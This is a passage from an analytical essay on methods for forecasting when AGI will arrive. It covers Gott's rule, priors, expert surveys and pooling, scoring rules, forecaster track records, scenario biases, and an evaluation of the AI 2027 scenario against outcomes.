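All these figures are for AGI by 2036. The central and high figures for computation already give half their weight to a late start. Davidson gave each kind of trial equal weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, which produced an overall estimate of 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

### Gott's argument from elapsed time

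The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a similar rule by asking how long existing things will last. Futility Closet's *The Copernicus Method* (2012) recounts the first example, the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old at the time. If nothing was special about that moment, there was a 50% chance that it was in the middle half of the wall's life. In that case, the wall would last between one third of its current age and three times its current age, or between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The wall came down in 1989, about 20 years later.

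With 95% confidence, the moment of observation falls between 1/40 and 39/40 of the way through something's lifespan, so its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. The chance that its future will last at least Y times as long as its past is 1/(1 + Y). Gott's paper *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) used this reasoning to estimate a total lifespan of 0.2 million to 8 million years for the human species.

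Setting Y = t/T gives Sevilla and Erdil's formula. At the end of 2020, the formula implied a 95% chance that AGI was between 1.6 and about 2,500 years away, and a 20% chance that it would arrive by 2036.

Gott (2007) also reports tests of the rule in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*. Of 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day the 1993 paper came out, 40 had since closed, all within their 95% intervals. Of 312 world leaders whose outcomes were settled, 295 (94.55%) left office within theirs.

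These results show good calibration across a random collection, but a forecaster usually asks about one member of it whose age is known. According to Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, Gott's reasoning no longer applies at that point. What matters then is how long such things usually last. If S(x) is the probability that one lasts longer than x, the chance that something of age a lasts at least Y times as long again is

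$$\frac{S((1+Y)a)}{S(a)}$$

This equals 1/(1 + Y) only if doubling the age always halves the share of survivors, which isn't true of dogs. For a 14-year-old dog, Gott's rule gives an even chance of at least another 14 years, which would take it close to the record age of 29.4. Gott replies that the rule works for a random dog and shouldn't be applied only to the oldest or youngest. That defends the rule's success rate across all dogs, but the rule still gives a poor forecast for a dog known to be old.

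Caves would reserve Gott's rule for things with no identifiable time scale. Gott accepts that data on lifespans give narrower ranges, and he recommends the rule mainly where no such data exist, as with intelligent species. Bill Clinton's presidency shows how much other information can narrow the range. On day 127, he had 2,795 days left in office. Gott's rule, applied from that day, gave a range of 3 to 4,953 more days. The records of earlier presidents narrowed this to 72 to 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional rules narrowed it to 226 to 2,796.

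Even one simple fact about how an event comes about can improve on a forecast based only on elapsed time. The Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917, so in 1996 Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Caves calculates that treating them as one of 30 equally good teams would have given 26%. They won in 2005. One win is weak evidence that the second method is better, but that method at least takes into account how teams win titles.

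### Indifference over years or over computation

Laplace and Gott both rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them, but the result depends on how one describes the possibilities. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* applies Gott's argument to a random observer instead of a random moment. If the number of observers grows exponentially, half of them live within one doubling time of the end. AI research growing by 11% a year doubles in under seven years, so a random AI researcher in 2020 should have given AGI an even chance of arriving by about 2027. Treating 2020 as a random moment in the field's history moves the date for an even chance to 2084.

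The conflict remains even when forecasters agree on every fact. Davidson considers forecasters who agree at the end of 2020 that training AGI needs at least 10²¹ operations, roughly what a human brain performs in two weeks. They give an 80% chance that it needs no more than 10⁴¹, an estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Davidson spreads the 80% evenly over the 20 powers of ten in between, 4% for each. AI developers had already trained systems with enough computation to cover the first 2.7 of these without producing AGI, which raises the probability of each remaining one to about 4.5%. If training computation grows by another 6.3 powers of ten by 2036, the chance of AGI by then is 28%.

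A forecaster could instead spread the probability evenly over years. If spending stays flat after 2036 and the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, developers reach 10⁴¹ operations around 2127. The remaining range still holds 78% of the probability, or about 0.7% a year.

| Indifferent over | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2060 | AGI by 2127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 12% | 29% | 78% |
| Powers of ten of computation | 28% | 41% | 78% |
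| Amount of computation | about 0% | about 0% | 78% |

The last row is close to zero until the end because nine-tenths of the amounts up to 10⁴¹ are above 10⁴⁰. The first two rows would match if computation grew by the same percentage every year, but in this example growth slows after 2036. Ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer one row over another. A forecaster might prefer powers of ten because each tenfold increase in computation seems to bring a similar amount of progress, but that is a claim about how AI works.

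Sevilla and Erdil tried to settle the choice of prior by requiring that it stay the same whether time is measured in months or years. Only one prior for the rate of events meets this condition. When the record contains no events, however, that prior gives the absurd result that there will certainly never be one. They had to add an imaginary success to get a usable rule, so the symmetry argument fails for events that have never happened. Davidson came to distrust priors justified by simplicity or symmetry, and recommends basing priors on reference classes wherever possible.

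### When evidence should take over

A prior of this kind is a good check on extreme confidence. Suppose someone in 2020 gave AGI a 1% chance by 2036 because researchers had been failing for 64 years. In the yearly version, that figure requires an f of about 1/1500, so before the first failure this person must have expected AGI to take about 1,500 years. No value of f gives more than 20%, so anyone who put the chance at 50% needed evidence beyond the years of failure.

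Davidson asks what probability of AGI by 2036 someone should assign if they went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. The answer leaves out what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, so it is not a forecast for anyone who has that evidence. They can treat it as a starting point and multiply its odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't.

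Evidence other than continued failure can change the estimate quickly. It would take another 364 years of failure to halve a yearly chance of 1/364, but evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11.5 would raise Davidson's 8% to 50%. Three independent observations with likelihood ratios of 2.3 each would be enough.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is at least that strong. On the yearly formula with f = 1/300, six more years without AGI reduce the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%. But over the same six years, AI took over enough of AI research to make progress about 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's estimate. Suppose such a speed-up by 2026 had a 50% chance if AGI arrives by 2036 and a 2% chance if it doesn't. (In the second case, the yearly formula puts the median wait at nearly four more centuries.) The likelihood ratio is 25, and the 2.6% becomes 40%.

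Those two percentages are guesses, and a ratio of 5 would give only 12%. The choice of f also still matters, since a ratio of 25 gives 19% with f = 1/1000 and 60% with f = 1/100. But even the skeptic's 19% is about 20 times what the same formula gives without the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were more cautious than the AI Futures Project, but their figures still imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The yearly formula with f = 1/300 now gives 3.4% by the same date. The record of failure is no longer a reasonable basis for forecasting AGI, though it remains one for technologies whose development nobody can yet measure.

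## Distributions elicited from experts and forecasters

People who follow AI research have much more evidence to draw on than the number of years in which the field has failed to reach its goal. Surveys and forecasting tournaments collect their judgments as probabilities, and analysts pool the answers into one credence distribution. The result depends on the wording of the question and the method of pooling, as well as on what the respondents know.

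### Asking for a distribution

A full forecast of when an event will happen is a curve showing the probability that it will have happened by each year. Few people could draw such a curve from intuition, so surveys ask for a few points on it. They can ask how likely the event is by certain years, or by what year it reaches certain probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky describe the second method for book sales. A publisher who sees a 1% chance of selling fewer than 3,000 copies and a 1% chance of selling more than 25,000 has given a 98% interval, and further questions fill in the curve between those points.

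AI researchers give different curves when asked for probabilities at fixed years than when asked for years at fixed probabilities, though the two methods should produce the same curve. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of the 2,778 researchers got fixed years and half got fixed probabilities. The questions were nearly the same as in 2016 and 2022. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers for "high-level machine intelligence," the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

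| Question | Median answers |
|---|---|
| In how many years will the chance reach 10%, 50% and 90%? | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| What is the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years? | 10%, 30% and 50% |

The wording alone moved the date for a 50% chance from 20 years away to 40. The difference was also large, and in the same direction, for other milestones, such as automating the job of a retail salesperson. The published results combine the two halves.

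Three points don't determine a curve, so analysts also have to choose its shape. The original analysis used the gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers and so can't pass through every set of three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski tried curves that match every answer exactly and found that the pooled result hardly changed, so this problem matters less than the wording.

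### Pooling the answers

Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 1%, 10% and 60%. Their mean is 23.7% and their median is 10%. Another method turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and takes the geometric mean:

$$\text{pooled odds} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

Converting the result back to a probability gives 10.6%. The methods differ most in how they treat extreme answers, as the table shows by lowering the lowest forecast to 0.1%.

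| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 60% | 23.7% | 10% | 10.6% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 60% | 23.4% | 10% | 5.2% |

That sensitivity is an advantage only if the forecaster who says 0.1% has good reason to be so sure. A single answer of zero would force the pooled odds to zero. In the 2023 survey, many respondents' curves are practically at 0% or 100% in almost any given year. Adamczewski therefore couldn't use this method without first trimming the extremes, and the result depended heavily on how much to trim.

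One can also pool the years instead of the probabilities, but their mean is useless. Asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, survey respondents gave a mean answer of 784,000 years and a median of 70. The median gives the same curve whether one pools years or probabilities. Adamczewski chose it for that reason, with very low confidence that it improves on the mean of probabilities.

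A pooled figure of 20% could come from a group whose members all said 20% or from one split between optimists and skeptics. The AI researchers were closer to the second case. For full automation by 2048, the middle half of their curves gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. When the question was whether every occupation would be automated by 2080 or 2100, their probabilities clustered near zero and near certainty. Adamczewski therefore recommends publishing the range of individual forecasts next to the pooled curve.

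### Scoring a forecast

Scoring rules compare a stated probability p with what happened. The Brier score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better under both rules.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, domain experts had given that outcome 8.6%. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, had given it 2.3%. The experts' scores are

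$$(1-0.086)^2 = 0.835 \qquad -\ln(0.086) = 2.45$$

| Forecast | Brier, gold | Logarithmic, gold | Brier, no gold | Logarithmic, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| Coin toss, 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.250 | 0.69 |

Both rules are "proper," meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. For someone who believes q but states p, the expected Brier score is

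$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when p = q.

The difference between two forecasts' logarithmic scores also measures how strongly a result favors one forecast over the other. The experts' and superforecasters' scores differ by 1.32, the logarithm of 3.7, because the experts gave the gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Without a medal, the result would have favored the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.07.

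### Questions that resolve only once

Kahneman and Tversky summarized early research in which people answered almanac-style questions and the true values fell outside their 98% intervals more than 25% of the time. They thought people's confidence depends too little on the quality of their evidence. When they asked people to estimate distances, 28% of the intervals missed for New Delhi to Peking, compared with 15% for London to Tel Aviv, which is about as far. People knew less about the first distance and gave wider ranges for it, but those ranges were still much too narrow.

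They also blamed anchoring and unstated assumptions. People start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it, and they assume, without saying so, that there will be no war or depression, for example. Urging people to spread out their extreme estimates barely helped. To correct the error, people would have to treat an outcome that feels like a 2% chance as something like 30%, and Kahneman and Tversky doubted that anyone could do this and still use their intuition.

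A forecaster predicting when the first AGI will arrive gets none of the repeated feedback that weather forecasters learn from. If people were wrong about AGI as often as they are on almanac questions, a range of dates given with 98% confidence would have about a 75% chance of containing the true date. The error rate for AGI may be different, but it would be surprising if people were better calibrated about AGI than about distances between cities.

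A track record can even favor the worse forecaster. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, anyone who says 0% has a better record than someone who correctly says 2%, and there is a 36% chance that this will still be true after 50 years. If the catastrophe happens once in those 50 years, the total Brier scores are almost the same, at 1.00 for the forecaster who said 0% and 0.98 for the one who said 2%, while the logarithmic scores are infinity and 4.9. The choice of scoring rule therefore matters a great deal for rare, important events, and a good Brier score in quiet years is weak evidence of skill at predicting upheavals.

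### Tasks or occupations

The definition of the milestone had an even larger effect on the 2023 survey than the choice between years and probabilities. Besides machines that can do every task, the questionnaire described "full automation of labor," the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the medians as 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. (Adamczewski's table of the earlier results has 2110 for occupations.)

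The gap is hard to defend. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, and the second question is only about whether such machines could be built. The respondents must have pictured different things from the two descriptions. Adamczewski found that other writers quoted the date for tasks far more often, so most readers have seen only the earlier date. Pooling both questions by the median gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't show which description came closer to what the researchers believe.

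Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in a newer survey wave, from December 2024, over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. AI solved one of them in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date. The researchers gave some probability to early dates, so this error doesn't prove they were miscalibrated, but it is large for a question close to their own field.

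### The record on AI questions

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts into a single prediction. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed 69 resolved questions out of 111 that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score on which higher is better and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the whole range gets zero. The average score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions about quantities. About 70% of the predictions scored above zero.

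The predictions showed no overall bias, but only because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They slightly overestimated economic indicators too, though that could be chance. Some questions had little to do with AI progress, including one set about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

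The persuasion tournament showed the same bias on benchmarks. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI test results.

| AI result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
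|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models helped with all four results, so the results were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. If they always happened together, that chance could be as high as 2.3%. The strength of the evidence against the superforecasters is somewhere between those extremes, so counting four separate failures overstates it.

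The participants overestimated progress in some technologies, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

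*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's regular panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. The panel has also mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd, a member, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Most members forecast lower scores, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

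In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model before the survey closed. Among forecasters who took part in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose 0.39 levels on the ten-level scale for superforecasters and 0.20 for experts.

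This pattern has exceptions. Todd says that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on economic output or employment by now. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a separate 2025 survey in which the pooled forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

### When the fine print decides the answer

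Some apparent errors come from the wording of the question. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in the panel's survey of August and September 2025, experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

But a solution counts only once the Clay Institute recognizes it, at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that this rule nearly excludes 2027, since the solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025. Mayland gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median expert's 10% for 2027 suggests that many people overlooked the rule or answered a looser question.

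The September 2026 solution can't count before September 2028, so the panel's 2030 forecast is still open. Todd calls a personal estimate of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off." That is right if the estimate was for when the problem would be solved, but if it answered the panel's question, it may turn out to be fine. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which is harder to defend.

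Another panel question asked when the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) explains that this didn't count because the models had already been released.

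The LEAP organizers asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress in 2030, but their report confusingly presented the answers as probabilities. The two can differ widely. For example, someone who thinks rapid progress is 80% likely might expect nearly every panelist to choose it. After titotal criticized the report in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the team corrected the wording but maintained that its main findings still held.

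### From short questions to long ones

The case for deferring to forecasters rests mostly on the accuracy of pooled forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, in which pooled forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Anyone who rejects the pooled forecast needs an alternative, and an individual's confident opinion is usually worse. In the persuasion tournament, the median forecast was far more accurate than the typical participant's.

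Most of that evidence comes from questions that resolve within hours, months or a few years. Sempere argues that forecasters learn from short-term questions to expect little change, which may be the wrong lesson for longer-term ones. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, found in earlier work that experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years out. In 2015 he wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead beyond the "excruciatingly obvious."

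Sempere also cites a more encouraging result, a Brier score of 0.07 for experts' 25-year forecasts of slow-changing political variables. This score is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the events happened 7.6% of the time, a forecaster who always said 7.6% would also score 0.07. The variables were also selected for changing slowly, whereas a transformative technology matters because it would change things quickly.

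AI forecasters offer another test of whether general forecasting skill carries over to questions about AI. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026), ten professional forecasters scored higher than a team of the ten best AI systems, but the difference was well within chance. Alexander reports that such systems match or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that both have underestimated AI progress every year. General forecasting skill evidently wasn't enough to correct that error. Domain experts did somewhat better on AI in the persuasion tournament, though their forecasts were also too low.

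To test whether short-run accuracy was related to long-run beliefs, the institute compared participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero. Short-run accuracy is therefore no basis for choosing between optimistic and pessimistic estimates for 2100, though this doesn't show that the estimates are wrong.

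It makes sense to give pooled forecasts a lot of weight on clearly worded questions that resolve within a year or two, after adjusting forecasts of AI capabilities toward faster progress. The same adjustment is harder to justify for forecasts of economic effects, which have erred in both directions. For AGI or anything decades away, the spread between individual forecasts is at least as informative as the pooled median.

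Another test of the tournament's forecasts will come in 2030, from a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts by a factor of nine, but a no would barely distinguish the two groups, favoring the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1.

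## Imagined scenarios and the probabilities people give them

Survey respondents who estimate when AGI will arrive have no past cases to consult, so many of them presumably imagine how it might happen. People tend to judge an event likely if they can easily imagine a believable way for it to happen, which Kahneman and Tversky called the simulation heuristic. The heuristic often works, because common events tend to be easy to imagine. But how easily people imagine an event also depends on how the story is told, which doesn't affect whether the event will happen.

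### What people find easy to imagine

In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known example, two men share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after both their flights were due to leave. Mr. Crane learns that his flight left on time, while Mr. Tees learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. In a sample of students, 96% said that Mr. Tees would be more upset. Both men had expected to miss their flights and both did, so the only difference is that arriving five minutes earlier is easier to imagine than arriving 30 minutes earlier. The question was about feelings, so this is only indirect evidence about forecasts.

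A second study looked at which changes people imagine. About 120 students read about Mr. Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car at an intersection. In one version Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left work early. The students completed the sentence "If only..." as his family might have. Thirty-three answers focused on the route when it was unusual, compared with eight when it was his normal one. Sixteen focused on the departure time when he left early, compared with two when he left at the normal time. Nobody wrote that Jones would have survived if he had reached the intersection two or three seconds sooner, although the exact timing was an extraordinary coincidence.

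Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people readily remove surprises from a story ("downhill" changes) but seldom add them ("uphill" changes). This is a problem for planning, because plans usually fail because of surprises. Kahneman and Tversky also suggested two other biases, but only as hypotheses, since there was little research on them. One is that people overestimate the probability of outcomes that follow from dramatic events and underestimate the probability of those produced by slow, incremental change. The other is that people are biased toward outcomes with one plausible path and against outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways. This second bias could make people overestimate a technology project's chance of success, since such projects usually have one clear path to success and many obscure ways to fail.

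They also observed informally that a scenario's plausibility depends more on its weakest link than on the number of links. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the weakest link is 80%, but the chance of the whole story is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

With 20 such steps it is about 1%, though no single step has become any harder to believe.

The more often people picture themselves doing something, the more they expect to do it. Anyone who spends months writing about a possible future should therefore expect to find it more convincing by the end, even without new evidence. Repeatedly picturing how a past event might have gone differently can have the opposite effect and make the alternative seem less plausible, according to evidence cited by Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017).

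### How added detail raises estimates

Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. Judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether professionals commit it too. They studied 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. A separate study of 245 students used the same design.

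| Who answered | Event in 1983 | Added cause | Event alone | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US–Soviet relations suspended | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Students | Flood drowns over 1,000 in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means. In all three cases, the more detailed story got the higher probability.

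Tversky and Kahneman think that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred than how likely both are to occur. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the second. In another experiment, which supports this explanation, 115 students judged whether it was more probable that Mr. F., a man picked at random from a health survey, had had a heart attack or that he had had one and was over 55. Of these students, 58% wrongly chose the second option. When the man over 55 was a different person, Mr. G., only 29% made the error, because his age no longer helped to explain Mr. F.'s heart attack.

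The Istanbul result doesn't show which of the two estimates was wrong. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who judged the suspension alone may not have thought of Poland. If so, 0.14% was too low, and the scenario supplied a cause they had overlooked. A forecaster who gives a detailed story a higher probability than its ending alone has to change one of the numbers, and sometimes they should raise the probability of the ending.

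### Imagining more than one path

Dougherty, Gettys and Thomas (1997), in *The Role of Mental Simulation in Judgments of Likelihood*, studied how thinking of several explanations for an event affects the probability people give to one of them. As Niedermeier (1999), in *The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making*, describes it, people read short accounts of events with unclear causes, such as the death of a firefighter on duty. They judged the probability of one cause, such as smoke inhalation, and listed every thought they had while doing so. People who had considered several causes gave the named cause a lower probability. In a second experiment, Dougherty and colleagues varied how likely the imagined causes were, and this also changed the judgments. The results suggested that people don't weigh every explanation they think of, but discard some by checking them for consistency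 and looking for the strongest ones.

Niedermeier reviews other experiments that show the size of such effects. When people received three equally coherent explanations for an unusual event, they gave a particular one a probability of about 33% on average. With five explanations, they gave it about 20%. In an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, people estimated how likely each listed cause was to explain a car's failure to start. When some causes were left off the list, people gave the remaining ones higher probabilities, even though the list still included "all other problems." The probability people give an explanation can therefore depend on how many alternatives they are shown.

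In two sets of experiments with murder mysteries, introducing more suspects did not reliably weaken belief that the first was guilty. Niedermeier suggests that people keep the explanation they treat as primary until a plausible rival replaces or discredits it. If so, a forecaster may gain little from sketching a few alternatives after writing one detailed scenario, and would do better to develop the alternatives before settling on a favorite.

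These experiments concerned events that had already happened. A forecaster also has to separate different outcomes from different routes to the same outcome. Imagining how AI research might stall is a reason to lower the probability of AGI by 2030. If the forecaster imagines a second way to build AGI, that may lower the probability of the first way, but not the probability that AGI arrives.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

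People who know about the conjunction fallacy can make the opposite mistake. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Yudkowsky used this as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. By the time he wrote about it in 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

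Multiplying is correct if each probability takes the earlier stages as given:

$$P(A_1, \dots, A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

Yudkowsky describes three mistakes people make. They don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding. They overlook other routes to the outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make any event look nearly impossible. The wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that such arguments may be more persuasive to readers who have heard of the conjunction fallacy.

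The first mistake can be very large. Take the ten steps at 80% again, but suppose that they share a cause, such as how much money goes into the technology. There is a 62.5% chance that conditions are good, in which case each step has a 98% chance. Otherwise each step has a 50% chance. Any single step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is

$$0.625 \times 0.98^{10} + 0.375 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 51\%$$

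This is nearly five times the 11% chance if the steps were independent. Each success is evidence that conditions are good, so the second step has an 87% chance once the first has happened, and the fourth has a 94% chance once the first three have.

Overlooking other routes to the same outcome matters about as much. If a technology could arrive by any of five independent routes, each with an 11% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 44%, even though each route on its own will probably fail.

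Multiplying stages also has defenders. Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities took the earlier steps as given and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. A commenter answered that conditioning on some 30 steps is very hard. The commenter read Kaufman as giving only about a 3% chance that a person is successfully frozen and stays frozen. If that did happen, the commenter argued, it would probably be because cryonics had become big and successful, which would also improve the odds of revival. Another commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, multiplied stages all the time.

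"Fallacy" is therefore too harsh a word for multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, though the result is only as good as the conditional probabilities used. A useful check is to estimate directly the chance that the first five steps all happen, before multiplying. If each step is given 80%, the product is 33%. A forecaster whose direct estimate is 60% has made a mistake and should find it before going on to the other five steps.

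### How *AI 2027* was written

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has far more than ten steps. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose systems automate coding and then become superintelligent during 2027, while a Chinese rival stays close behind. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, or wargames, and on feedback from more than 100 people. The team wrote the first ending, in which the race continues, by asking what would happen next, without aiming for any particular result. They then decided to show a more hopeful outcome, a slowdown, and looked for a path to it from roughly the same premises. The site presents the two endings side by side, but that is no reason to think they are equally likely.

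The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a wargame that takes eight to 14 players about four hours. It starts in April 2027 of the scenario, the last point at which the AI Futures Project considers the story anywhere close to a robust prediction. At that point, an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen in every game, an invasion of Taiwan in some and a third world war in a few.

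A wargame is a good way to find moves that a single writer would miss, since each player looks after one side's interests. But the share of games in which a result occurs is not its real probability. If a world war broke out in three games out of 30, that would not mean the real chance is 10%, because every game starts from the same assumed crisis and the players are not the people who would make the decisions.

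The scenario is set in 2027, the authors' most likely year (the mode), but their medians were later. This happens when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. For example, a forecaster might give 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spread the remaining 48% thinly over later years and never. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that 2027 is wrong, and the total passes 50% only in 2029. A reader who mistakes the most likely year for the median will therefore expect the event too soon.

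### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* makes many numerical predictions, so its authors could check them against what happened. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

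| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation of an AI company | June 2025 | October 2025 |

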